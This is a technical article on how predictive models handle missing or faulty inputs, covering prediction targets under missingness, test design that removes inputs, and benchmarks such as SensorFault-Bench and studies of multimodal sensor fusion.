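The correlation r falls as the gap lengthens. If r is 0.9 after one hour and shrinks by the same factor every hour, holding the last value is better than using the estimate from X₁ for one hour and better than filling in zero for six hours. After a day, r is about 0.08 and the error from holding is 1.94. A system that holds values without a time limit will therefore do well in a test with short gaps and badly in a long outage. A simple improvement is to multiply the old value by r, which moves it towards the mean as the gap lengthens. The error is then 1 − r² + 0.10,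 which never exceeds 1.10.

In a real system nobody knows the formula, but the assessor can estimate the same split by training a second model without the input. If the deployed model's error is 1.10 during the fault and the second model's is 0.46, better handling could remove most of the loss. If the two errors are about the same, the remedy is probably another sensor. This comparison works as long as the gaps are unrelated to the outcome. If they are related, the absence is informative about the outcome, and the best attainable error may be lower than the second model's.

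### Two targets for prediction

Catoire and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that a model might aim for when inputs are missing. In the notation used above for missingness mechanisms, they are

P(Y | X_obs) and P(Y | X_obs, M).

The values-only target, P(Y | X_obs), is the probability of the outcome given the values that arrived. The pattern-aware target, P(Y | X_obs, M), also takes into account which values arrived. (Catoire and colleagues call them missingness-unconditional and missingness-conditional.)

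Their example is a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether the patient takes anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say what medication they take, so an injury is more likely when the field is empty. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a brain injury, and 60 of these cannot report their medication. Of the 900 without an injury, 90 cannot report it. Suppose the drugs themselves are unrelated to the injury. The values-only target is then 10% for everyone, while the pattern-aware target is 40% (60/150) for patients with an empty field and 4.7% (40/850) for the rest.

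The two targets agree when the outcome is unrelated to the observation pattern among cases with the same observed values. If staff skip a test for all patients under 40, regardless of their condition, the absence adds nothing to a model that already uses age. Data that are missing completely at random also meet this condition, but data that are MAR may not. In the brain-injury example, the absence depends on the outcome. The training file records the outcome, so the data can count as MAR there, and the usual textbook methods apply. When the model is used at the bedside, the outcome is still unknown, and the empty field is evidence about it.

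When the targets differ, the pattern-aware one has the lower ideal error. It uses the pattern in addition to everything the values-only target uses, and extra information can't raise the ideal error because a predictor doesn't have to use it. In the invented example, the Brier score is 0.090 for the values-only target and 0.074 for the pattern-aware one. Catoire and colleagues simulated five missingness mechanisms with up to 70% of one input missing. The ideal errors were identical under the two mechanisms that met the condition for agreement, and the pattern-aware error was lower under the other three. However, reaching the ideal error requires enough cases of every pattern, and in the Bordeaux data only two patients were missing all three inputs that could be absent.

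The pattern-aware target is also easier to learn from data, because every training case comes with its own pattern and developers can simply count outcomes. The values-only target requires information that the data lack. To find the injury rate among all patients on anticoagulants, a developer would need to know which of the 150 patients with no recorded answer take them. Multiple imputation replaces this missing information with an assumption, usually that the data are MAR.

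### What doctors' decisions to test reveal

Hospital records contain a lot of this kind of information. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, apart from those over 89 or with unknown age or sex. They measured how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended.

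The first analysis used only whether each patient had had a test, not its result, and adjusted for age, sex and race. The presence of a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. A missing result can therefore be associated with better survival for one test and worse survival for another, even in the same patient.

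The team then compared two kinds of model for each test, one using the result and the other using only the timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the same test was last done). Among the 174 tests where at least one of these improved on age, sex and race alone, timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%). Timing is informative because doctors rarely order, for example, a blood count in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, but among those tested at 4 pm it was 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones.

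These comparisons have limits. Agniel and colleagues kept the models simple, with one laboratory test in each, so a model that also used diagnoses and medication would probably gain less from timing. The records date from 2005–06, and testing habits at the two Boston hospitals may differ from those elsewhere. But the study leaves little doubt that the decision to order a test carries information. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found a similar pattern among 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 on a standard scale of health before surgery had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class. An evaluation that keeps only patients with plenty of results will therefore measure the model's performance on sicker patients.

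In the Bordeaux data, severe injuries were much more common among patients with no oxygen entry than among those with one. Among patients with an entry, the rate of severe injury was 18% whether oxygen was low (9 of 50) or normal (90 of 507). The low-oxygen rate is imprecise because the group was small, but a model trained on these records would learn much more from whether a reading was missing than from the reading itself.

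Imputing missing values does not necessarily remove information about which values were measured. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system that imputes 39 laboratory values before it predicts complications, and notes that the prediction model can still partly access the pattern of measurements. A developer who wants predictions to depend only on the values themselves can't assume that imputation achieves this.

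### How a missingness shift reverses the advantage

In the brain-injury example, suppose a software fault empties the medication field for all 1,000 patients. The pattern-aware model now assigns everyone a risk of 40%, although the real rate is still 10%. Its Brier score rises from 0.074 to 0.180, while that of a values-only model stays at 0.090. If the hospital instead links its system to pharmacy records so that the field is always full, the pattern-aware model assigns everyone a risk of 4.7%, less than half the real rate. Its Brier score is then 0.093, so it loses its advantage over the values-only model even though the hospital's data have improved.

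The values-only target does not change in either case, because it depends only on how the inputs and the outcome are related. It is therefore the safer target where the missingness mechanism is likely to change, provided the developers' assumptions about the missing values were right. Catoire and colleagues describe this trade-off but did not measure the effect of a change in the mechanism.

In a 2023 message to the scikit-learn mailing list, *classification model that can handle missing values w/o learning from missing values*, a user described boosted trees trained on data in which one group of inputs was missing 90% of the time. Positive cases were much more common where the group was present, so the trees learned to associate its presence with a positive outcome. In the data on which the model had to work, the group was always present, and the model predicted "way too many positives".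 A test that only removes inputs would not have revealed this problem, because complete data caused it.

### Why almost any filler can work in theory

The zero in the two-input example caused such large errors because the model was not trained with zero as a filler. Suppose the developers also replaced every missing X₂ with zero during training. A real reading of X₂ is practically never exactly zero, so an exact zero marks a gap. A filler of 7 would work equally well. A flexible model can then learn to return 1.8X₁ when X₂ is exactly zero and X₁ + X₂ otherwise. Its error is 0.46 during gaps and 0.10 the rest of the time, the best possible in both cases.

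Le Morvan and colleagues proved that, for almost every fixed way of filling gaps from the observed values, a sufficiently powerful learner trained on the filled data approaches the lowest attainable error as the amount of data grows. This holds for any number of incomplete inputs and any missingness mechanism, including missing not at random (MNAR). The lowest attainable error here is that of the best predictor that also knows which inputs are missing, because the filled data retain that information.

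The proof requires conditions that a deployed system rarely meets in full, including unlimited data. The function in the example jumps at X₂ = 0. When X₁ is 1.5, it returns 1.501 if X₂ is 0.001 and 2.7 if X₂ is 0. Learners need many cases to reproduce such jumps, and with d inputs there can be 2ᵈ patterns of observed and missing inputs (about 10¹⁵ for fifty inputs), each with its own best function.

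The learner must also be flexible enough to change its weight on X₁ when X₂ is missing, and a linear model fitted to the two inputs alone can't do this. If half the values of X₂ are missing completely at random and are replaced with zero, the best linear fit is about 1.59X₁ + 0.53X₂. Its error is 0.50 during gaps, which is close to the ideal, but 0.22 when both inputs are present, more than twice what it was before. Adding only a missingness indicator does not help, because in a linear model it just adds a constant. The model also needs the product of the indicator and X₁, which lets the weight on X₁ change during a gap. Catoire and colleagues suspect that the lack of such products explains why their model with indicators had the worst score in Bordeaux.

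Finally, the missingness mechanism and the filler must stay as they were in training. If an update recalculates the average and starts filling gaps with 0.02 instead of 0, the ideal function from the example will treat 0.02 as a real reading and return X₁ + 0.02, and the error during gaps will go back to 1.10. A real learner's output would change less abruptly, but the filler is as much a part of the trained model as its weights, so the two should be stored and updated together.

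The theorem holds for "almost every" filler, but the exceptions include some that engineers might well choose. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two thermometers, and the software replaces the reading of either one, when it fails, with the reading of the other. The model then receives two equal numbers whichever thermometer has failed. If the outcome is X₁ + 2X₂ plus noise, and both fields hold the value x, the best prediction is 2.6x when the second thermometer is missing and 2.8x when the first is. No amount of data would let the model distinguish the two cases, but an indicator for each thermometer would. The theorem also assumes inputs on a continuous scale, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no fields such as the vaccination records described earlier.

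The most accurate guess at a missing value is not always the best filler either. Suppose the outcome is X₁² + X₂², with the same correlation of 0.8. Filling in the expected value of X₂ makes the second term 0.64X₁², but the average of X₂² given X₁ is 0.64X₁² + 0.36. A model built for complete data will therefore predict 0.36 too low on average at every value of X₁, even if the expected value is estimated perfectly. Le Morvan and colleagues remove this bias by filling in the square root of 0.64X₁² + 0.36, although that is a poor estimate of X₂. When they trained a neural network on data filled with expected values, its error came close to the best attainable in their simulations, so retraining can largely make up for the bias.

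## Designing a test that removes inputs and measures the loss

To measure how much accuracy a system loses over many cases when inputs are missing, an assessor has to remove inputs from cases with known outcomes and compare the errors with and without them. Knowing what the software substitutes for a missing value is enough only to predict the model's output for a single case.

### The paired comparison

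The assessor first fixes the model's weights, the fillers and the decision thresholds, so that the test uses the system exactly as it will run. The assessor then takes held-out cases, which played no part in training or tuning, chooses observation patterns from the inventory, and runs each case through the system twice, once intact and once with inputs removed. The assessor should remove inputs at the source, before any program fills the gap, or the test will skip software that may mishandle it. The true outcome of each case stays the same in both runs.

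Forecasting tests can easily break this last condition, because the failing sensor often also supplies the outcome. If a test freezes a turbine's power reading and scores the forecast against the frozen readings, a model that repeats the last value will look perfect. Windmann and colleagues corrupt only the forecaster's input history and score the forecast against the original later readings.

Testing the same cases with and without the fault also makes the result more precise, because a case that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other. For example, the squared errors of 1,000 cases might have a standard deviation of 1 in both runs and a correlation of 0.9 between runs. If the fault raises the average squared error by 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.05 ± 0.028. With two separate groups of 1,000 cases, the interval would be 0.05 ± 0.088, which includes zero,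 so the test would not establish that the fault does any harm.

The bootstrap is the usual way to get an interval for a ratio of two errors. The assessor randomly draws as many cases as the test contains, with replacement, and recomputes both errors and their ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. The units drawn should be independent, so patients are better than visits, and weeks are better than hours. On the wind-turbine data, Windmann and colleagues give a degradation ratio of 1.064 for one model, with an interval from 1.056 to 1.072, based on 10,000 test windows of 102 hours each. But the test period lasted only about 5,200 hours, so it contains only about 50 windows that do not overlap. The uncertainty about another year of data must be considerably larger than this interval.

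Removing values can simulate an equipment failure, but not a doctor's decision to skip a blood test because the patient looks well, since the assessor can remove results only from patients who had the test. Where the absence of a value may carry information, the assessor should also test the system on cases that were incomplete from the start. The assessor can measure the system's error on these cases, but can't calculate the ratio of that error to the error with complete inputs, because no complete version exists.

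### Choosing what to remove

The simplest design removes one input at a time and ranks the inputs by how much performance drops. This underrates inputs that can replace each other. In the earlier example, where the outcome is X₁ + X₂ plus noise and the inputs have a correlation of 0.8, losing either input raises the best attainable error from 0.10 to 0.46. Losing both raises it to 3.70, whereas adding the two separate increases would give an estimate of only 0.82.

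Random masks hide each value with a fixed probability. They cover many combinations of missing values with little computation and imitate scattered packet loss fairly well. In a time series, however, a single missing reading has neighbours on both sides, so almost any method of filling the gap will come close to the true value. Masking a continuous block removes those neighbours too. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) hid the same number of readings in both ways, between 5% and 30% of each series, on 64 datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. The best of three classifiers averaged 81.5% with scattered gaps and 70.4% with a single block. On these datasets, a team that tested with scattered gaps would have overestimated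 accuracy by about 11 points for a system whose sensors drop out for long stretches.

Where logs exist, the assessor can copy whole patterns of missing data from them, including burst lengths and joint failures, onto intact cases. But this can break the link between a gap and the conditions in which it occurred. If a sensor ices up in January, copying its gaps onto data from July tests the model in the wrong weather. Matching each pattern to a case with similar observed values, such as the same month and temperature, largely solves this when the data are missing at random (MAR), but is not enough when failures depend on the missing value itself. Logs contain only failures that have already happened, so the assessor has to add rare ones from the inventory by hand.

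### Removing the most harmful inputs

Averages over many gaps do not reveal how bad the worst one is. Globerson and Roweis (2006) dealt with this in training, by preparing a classifier for the most harmful deletion of up to K inputs. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) describes their method as minimising the hinge loss in an adversarial worst case. Leaving aside the usual penalty on large weights, the aim is to choose weights w that minimise

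Σᵢ max over S of max(0, 1 − yᵢ Σⱼ∉S wⱼxᵢⱼ), where S contains at most K inputs.

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for case i, coded +1 or −1, and S is the set of deleted inputs. The approach is called minimax because training finds the weights that do best when an imagined adversary picks the worst S for each case.

Suppose the correct answer for a case is +1 and K is 1. In model A, the three inputs contribute 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the score, and in model B they contribute 0.9 each. With all inputs present, both scores are above 1, so neither model has any loss. Removing the most helpful input lowers model A's score to 0.6, giving a loss of 0.4, and model B's to 1.8, which still gives no loss. B is therefore better under the minimax rule, although A had the higher score on intact data.

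For a linear model, an assessor can find the most harmful set of inputs to delete by sorting their contributions. Other models may require testing every combination, which means 19,600 runs per case to delete three of fifty inputs and about 10 billion to delete ten. A common shortcut is to delete the most harmful input, then the most harmful of those left, and so on. This can miss two inputs that substitute for each other, because losing only one does little damage.

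Training a model for random deletions can work better than training it for the worst case. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* reports fewer errors from training for random deletions than from the worst-case method of Globerson and Roweis, and concludes that it is better to consider the average case. In a test, the worst case still gives a useful upper limit on the damage, provided that S includes only combinations of inputs that the inventory lists as able to fail together. Otherwise the limit may come from a combination that no real fault could produce.

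Another check, which needs no outcome data, counts the cases in which the missing input could not have changed the decision. For example, a system might raise an alarm when 2X₁ + X₂ exceeds 10, where X₂ always lies between 0 and 4. If X₁ is 6, the score is between 12 and 16, so the alarm sounds whatever the value of X₂. If X₁ is 4, the score is between 8 and 12, so the decision depends on X₂. If X₂ could not change the decision in 85% of cases, losing it can alter at most 15% of decisions.

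This limit holds for every missingness mechanism, including MNAR, but only if the filler also lies between 0 and 4. A filler of −999 would keep the alarm from sounding in both examples. The limit concerns agreement with the decision made from complete data, and that decision may be wrong. With a decision tree, the assessor can follow both branches at every split on the missing input, but trying a range of values in a neural network may miss an extreme result between two of them.

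### SensorFault-Bench as a full example

Windmann and colleagues' benchmark from May 2026, SensorFault-Bench, puts many of these choices into one procedure. It has four forecasting tasks, each with 96 hours of history as input. Two predict a single quantity for the next 6 hours: fine-particle pollution in Beijing, from 12 channels, and the power of a wind turbine, from 65. The other two predict every channel for the next 96 hours. One covers 7 measurements on an electricity transformer, and the other covers 862 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The benchmark applies eight faults, one at a time:

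| Fault | Change to the input | At severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | constant offset | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | variation shrinks | to 25% |
| Noise | random error in every reading | standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | one false reading per channel | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | half the window runs too slowly | by a factor of 5 |
| Time compression | half the window runs too fast | by a factor of 10 |
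| Stuck sensor | one reading repeats | for all but the first hour |
| Missing data | all channels lose the same stretch | for half the window |

The benchmark draws a severity between 0 and 1 uniformly at random for each window. For missing data, severity sets the length of the gap, which is 24 hours at 0.5 and 48 hours at 1. For the other faults, it also sets how many channels are affected, from one channel up to half of them.

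This test is milder than it sounds because almost all the gaps end before the forecast begins. A gap can start at any hour after the first, so a 24-hour gap has 72 possible positions, and only one of them includes the final hour. Over all severities, about one gap in 70 is still open when the forecast begins. The benchmark therefore mostly measures the effect of past outages. These do not affect a forecaster that repeats the latest reading, though it would do badly during an ongoing outage. To test for ongoing outages, an assessor should make every gap last until the moment of prediction.

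Windmann and colleagues report three figures for each model. MSE_clean is the error on intact data. For each fault p, they compute the error MSE_p, averaged over severities, and the degradation ratio

D_p = MSE_p / MSE_clean.

The worst-scenario score D_w is the largest of the eight ratios, and the absolute error under fault, MSE_w, is the largest of the eight errors. Both come from the same fault, so MSE_w = D_w × MSE_clean. The road-traffic results for five of the seven models illustrate why a reader needs all three:

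| Model | MSE_clean | D_w | MSE_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same hour of the previous day | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.684 | 1.177 | 0.806 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 0.575 | 1.265 | 0.728 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.453 | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained transformer) | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |

PatchTST has the lowest clean error, DLinear the lowest ratio and ModernTCN the lowest error under fault. The clean error doesn't measure the effect of faults. The ratio doesn't account for how accurate the model is without faults, so the method that repeats the previous day looks robust, although its error under fault is twice PatchTST's. The error under fault combines accuracy with sensitivity, so a developer can't tell from it which of the two to improve. It may also come from a different fault for each model, so anyone choosing a model for one known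 fault should compare the errors under that fault.

Taking the largest ratio instead of the mean also changes how models compare. On the transformer data, PatchTST and Chronos-2 have nearly the same mean ratio over the eight faults (1.163 and 1.170), but their largest ratios are 1.312 and 1.448.

On the wind turbine data, ModernTCN and DLinear had slightly lower errors than GRU, a recurrent network, with clean inputs (0.336 and 0.340 against 0.346). With faulty inputs, GRU had the lowest error, at 0.368 against 0.397 for ModernTCN and 0.428 for DLinear. Such rankings depend on how severe the faults are. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, ModernTCN narrowly overtook GRU on the turbine data, and PatchTST overtook ModernTCN on the road traffic data.

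Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST three times on the Beijing data, each time from a different random starting point and with a new search for the best settings. The clean errors were 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but the worst ratios were 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347. The second model was highly sensitive to a single false spike, although its clean error was close to the others'. A test result therefore applies to one trained model, and the team has to repeat the test after retraining.

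Chronos-2 is a large forecasting model trained on many other time series, and the benchmark used it without further training. With clean inputs, it did about as well as repeating the last reading on the Beijing data (an error of 0.349 against 0.353) and worse on the turbine data (0.401 against 0.389). On the other two datasets it was more accurate than repeating the previous day, but its worst ratio was the highest of any model, both times because of stuck sensors. These results do not rule out such models for incomplete data, because Chronos-2 was given no sign that anything was missing and has not been tested with a missingness indicator.

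The benchmark also tests seven methods for making forecasters more robust, comparing each with the same architecture without the method. None improved the clean error, the error under fault and the worst ratio on every dataset. Adversarial training, which adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the training inputs, lowered the worst ratio by an average of 0.136 in Beijing and 0.059 on the turbine, where noise and other false values did the most damage, but raised it by 0.023 on road traffic. Training on simulated faults of different kinds from those in the test lowered the worst ratio by 0.025 on road traffic, where lost data did the most damage. Combining several models came closest to improving all three measures. On average, it lowered both the clean error and the error under fault on all four datasets, but it slightly raised the worst ratio in Beijing.

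Choosing a method by its error on clean data can lead to larger errors when sensors fail. On road traffic data, RevIN, which rescales each channel by its own mean and standard deviation over the window, lowered the clean error by 0.063 but raised the error under fault by 0.071 and the worst ratio by 0.267. This may be because a stuck sensor distorts both the mean and the standard deviation.

### Damage that averages hide

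Overall accuracy can stay high while a model stops recognising the cases that matter most. In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) combined four databases of mass shootings in the United States, covering 6,968 incidents. They trained classifiers to predict an incident's risk class from facts such as the type of place and the perpetrator's age. The four risk classes were defined by the number of victims. They trained each classifier on three databases and tested it on the fourth. The largest database, the Gun Violence Archive, lacks five attributes for every incident: type of place, age, gender, race and mental health.

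Sharma and Sharma tested how much these attributes mattered by blanking them in all four databases and running the procedure again. Recall for the highest-risk class (the share of its incidents that the model finds) fell to zero on the three curated databases, from 0.54 on the Kaggle database, 0.64 on the one from the magazine *Mother Jones* and 0.80 on Stanford's.

Only 37 of the 334 incidents in the Stanford database belong to the highest class. A recall of 0.80 means the model found about 29 of them, so losing them all would lower overall accuracy by only 9 points if the other classes stayed the same. Averaging recall over the four databases is also misleading, because the fall from 0.50 to 0.19 suggests that the model kept some of its ability. All of the remaining 0.19 comes from the Gun Violence Archive, where recall rose from zero to 0.745 because the model put incidents in the highest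 class almost indiscriminately. Only one in 500 of those predictions was correct (a precision of 0.002).

Sharma and Sharma retrained the classifiers without the five attributes, so their test measures how much those attributes contributed. A model already in use that suddenly lost them might do better or worse than the retrained classifiers. The remaining attributes may still have held information about the highest class, because a recall of zero means only that the classifiers never ranked that class first for cases that belonged to it.

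They also tried to repair the original classifiers by adjusting the predicted probabilities to match the true class frequencies in each database. On the Archive, recall for the highest class stayed at zero, which they take as evidence that the missing attributes were the main problem. This evidence is weak because the highest class is much rarer in the Archive than in the other databases, so the adjustment made the model even less likely to predict it.

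### Calibration and subgroups

A test should compare predicted risks with observed frequencies on both intact and incomplete inputs, for subgroups as well as overall. Suppose 500 patients with kidney disease have a 20% risk of a complication and 500 without it have a 4% risk. A model can distinguish the two groups only by a blood test. If the blood test result is missing, the model gives everyone the average risk of 12%. It predicts 120 complications and 120 occur, so overall calibration is perfect. But it predicts 60 in each group, while 100 occur among the patients with kidney disease and 20 among the others. A hospital that treats patients with a predicted risk above 15% would then treat none of the patients with kidney disease, although their actual risk is 20%.

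Subgroup results need intervals even more than overall results, because they rest on fewer cases. In the Stanford database, with the attributes intact, the model that Sharma and Sharma audited found 22 of the 25 highest-risk incidents in which the media had attributed a mental-health problem to the perpetrator. It found 3 of the 7 recorded as involving no such problem, and 3 of the 5 where the field was unknown. Sharma and Sharma conclude that chance does not explain the gap between 88% and 43%, but the interval for the 43% runs from 10% to 82%, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. For groups this small, an assessor should report the counts and look for more cases before drawing conclusions about the effect of a fault.

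### When the validation gaps differ from the real ones

Developers often use validation data to choose among several models, so unrealistic gaps can lead them to choose the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026. They trained three classifiers on complete series, hid readings in the validation and test data, filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring readings, and chose the classifier with the best validation score. In half of the comparisons, the validation and test gaps were the same type. In the other half, one set had scattered gaps and the other had a block of missing readings.

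Choosing a classifier by validating with the wrong type of gap cost an average of 1.14 percentage points of balanced accuracy in the test, and the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 1.51 points. Accuracy fell on 49 of the 64 datasets. With 5% of the readings missing, the wrong type of gap did no harm, but at 30% it cost 2.46 points. Validating with the wrong type changed which classifier was chosen in about a third of comparisons, though in 37% of those cases the new choice happened to be better.

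Almost all of the loss from mismatched gaps occurred when the test had scattered gaps. One classifier, MiniRocket, was nearly always the best there, but developers who validated with blocks chose another too often. When the test had blocks, the loss was 0.44 points and the interval included zero. In a second experiment, where blocks could not wrap around from the end of a series to its start, this loss rose to 1.10 points and the interval excluded zero. The direction of the effect probably depends on which models are compared, and its size elsewhere can't be determined from three classifiers with artificial, purely random gaps. Matching the gaps takes little effort, however, and it matters more for estimating accuracy than for choosing a model. In this study, the choice of model changed accuracy by about one point, while accuracy differed by eleven points between scattered gaps and blocks.

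### Errors that invalidate a test

The most damaging error is to let hidden values leak into the imputer. If an assessor fits the imputer to the whole file before removing anything, an imputer that copies from the most similar record may find the patient's own intact record and return the true value. The assessor should fit the imputer only to the training data. In live forecasting, the imputer must not use later readings either. If a sensor reads 10 before a gap and 20 after it, a straight line puts 15 in the middle, but a system running during the gap has only the 10. Zhao and colleagues could use straight lines because they classified series whose recording had already ended.

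A test can also miss the inputs that matter. If only three of fifty inputs noticeably affect the output, and a random mask hides each input independently with probability 10%, all three remain available in 0.9³, or 73%, of cases. The average loss in performance will then look small, mainly because most cases are missing nothing important. An assessor should report the loss separately for cases where at least one of the three was hidden. Some teams remove only optional fields because the software will not run without the required ones. The report should then record that failure to run as the result for the required fields.

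Testing a single missing rate is risky because rates change. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) cites a year of traffic-speed data from the ride-hailing company DiDi in which 37% of values were missing from January to June and 23% from July to December. If values are missing completely at random (MCAR), the error for each observation pattern stays the same when the rate changes, so an assessor who has recorded the error for each pattern can calculate the average error at any rate. In the two-input example, with errors of 0.10 for complete cases and 0.46 for cases without X₂, the average error would be 0.23 if X₂ were missing in 37% of cases and 0.18 if it were missing in 23%.

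This shortcut is less safe under other mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues prove that under MAR, as under MCAR, the best prediction for given observed values and a given pattern of missing inputs stays the same when the mechanism changes, as long as the joint distribution of the inputs and the outcome does not change. But under MAR, the new mechanism may change which cases fall into each pattern, so the average error for a pattern can change. Under MNAR, even the best prediction can change, so the assessor has to repeat the test with new data.

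Finally, a test that removes inputs independently will understate the damage from joint failures. If X₁ and X₂ are each missing 10% of the time and fail independently, both are missing in 1% of cases, and the best attainable average error is

0.81 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.46 + 0.01 × 3.70 = 0.20.

If they share a cable and always fail together, both are missing in 10% of cases, and the average error is

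0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 3.70 = 0.46.

Each input has the same missing rate in both calculations, but the shared cable more than doubles the error.

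## Testing models that combine several sensors

A car with a camera and a lidar can stop detecting anything when only one of them fails, even if they have separate cables and power supplies and may never fail together. The remaining sensor is a backup only if the model can work with it alone, which a list of faults can't show.

### How fusion works and why one sensor dominates

Sensor fusion means computing one output from the data of several sensors. In most current models, each sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns the sensor's data into features, which are numbers that describe what the sensor picked up. A fusion step merges the features, for instance by adding them or placing them side by side, and the remaining layers compute the output from the result.

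Much of the research on missing sensors concerns 3D object detection, in which a model marks each car, pedestrian or other object near a vehicle with a box that gives its position, size and heading. Cameras capture colour and texture but measure distance poorly. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Many detectors merge the two kinds of data by projecting both onto a grid seen from above, called the bird's-eye view. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

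*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tests BEVFusion, a common detector of this kind, on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. BEVFusion scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.2 without the cameras and 0.0 without the lidar. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same scenes. About 34 of the 67 points that BEVFusion lost without the lidar therefore reflect missing information, and the other 33 reflect its inability to use the cameras alone.

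A model can depend too heavily on one sensor even if its training worked perfectly. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the car ahead, with independent errors of typically 1 metre and 3 metres. The most accurate weighted average gives the better sensor a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the car is 40 metres away and the software replaces the better reading with zero, the model returns about 4 metres, because it still gives the other reading a weight of only 0.1. The weaker sensor alone would typically have been right to within about 3 metres. A frozen reading is also dangerous. If the better sensor is stuck at 40 metres while the gap closes to 20, the model returns about 38.

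This over-reliance on one input is called modality dominance. According to *SiMO* (2026), such failures also occur because the layers after the fusion step learned to process merged features, which differ from the features of a single sensor.

The problem also occurs outside driving. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of model in 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. In 26 of them, models that used text and images did best, models trained on text alone came second, and models trained on both but tested without images did worst. Removing the images lowered F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by 4.7 points on average, with losses ranging from 0.1 to 20.3. The loss tended to be larger in architectures where the features of the two inputs interact closely.

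Even the dominant input may not work well alone after fusion. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, isolated the text pathway of a fused model and found that its accuracy had fallen from 74.9% to 56.4%. It is therefore worth comparing a fused model with one trained without the missing input, even when the dominant sensor still works.

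A dominant input can also do more harm when it is present and misleading than when it is absent. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested a model that combines text, audio and video on cases where they disagreed. With all three inputs, the model mostly followed the text and was right in 17–59% of these cases, depending on the test. Without the text, it was right in 63–87%. A test that only blanks a sensor would miss this effect, so the dominant sensor also needs a freeze test.

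### Which combinations to test

With n sensors, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one works, so four sensors need only 15 runs. Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, ran all 15 for five models that label every pixel of a simulated street scene. The inputs were a colour camera, a depth camera, a lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes, with 100 as a perfect result. One model, CMNeXt, scored as follows:

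| Working sensors | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 66.3 |
| Colour and depth | 66.3 |
| All except colour | 51.0 |
| All except depth | 22.9 |
| Lidar and event | 3.2 |

The system tolerates the loss of its lidar very well, but only because it hardly uses the lidar. The assessor would have missed that reason by only removing one sensor at a time. A test should remove each sensor to see whether the system needs it, and also run the system on that sensor alone to see whether the sensor could serve as a backup.

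Liao and colleagues also weight each combination by its probability. If each sensor fails independently 10% of the time, CMNeXt's expected score is 60.4. The plain average of the 15 scores is only 37.9, because it gives the loss of three sensors the same weight as having all four. But an expected score can obscure the effect of a common-cause failure. If the colour and depth cameras share a power supply and always fail together, also 10% of the time, the expected score falls only to 60.0, while the share of time the system is nearly blind, scoring about 3 or less, rises from 1% to 10%. A report should therefore list the worst combinations and their probabilities alongside the average.

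Partial loss needs separate tests because the drop in performance may not be proportional to the amount of missing data. When Liao and colleagues set a random quarter of the depth data to zero, the score of another model, MAGIC, fell from 66.1 to 44.0. Removing all of the depth data lowered it only a little further, to 42.8.

The effect of gaps in sensor data also depends on how much they overlap. A ten-second gap in the camera data and another in the lidar data may do little harm if the camera recovers before the lidar fails, because one sensor is always working. If the gaps overlap, the system has no input from either sensor for part of the time. An assessor can test this by keeping the length of the gaps fixed and varying the overlap from none to complete.

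Finally, a test should use a separate loss rate for each sensor. In *MissBench*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) trained and tested six methods that judge whether a speaker's opinion is positive or negative from language, sound and video. In one condition, each input was missing 30% of the time. In the other, the average was still 30%, but language, often the dominant input in such models, was missing 60% of the time, sound 10% and video 20%. On one dataset, all six methods were 3 to 13 percentage points less accurate in the second condition. On another, accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower.

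### MuteBench: missing channels and gaps in physiological data

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, May 2026) is the broadest comparison for medical signals. It covers six architectures trained on nine datasets with more than 390,000 samples in total. Two datasets contain electrocardiograms (ECGs), two come from intensive care, and the others cover sleep stages, heart sounds, physical activity (two datasets) and emotional states. The datasets have from 2 to 78 channels each.

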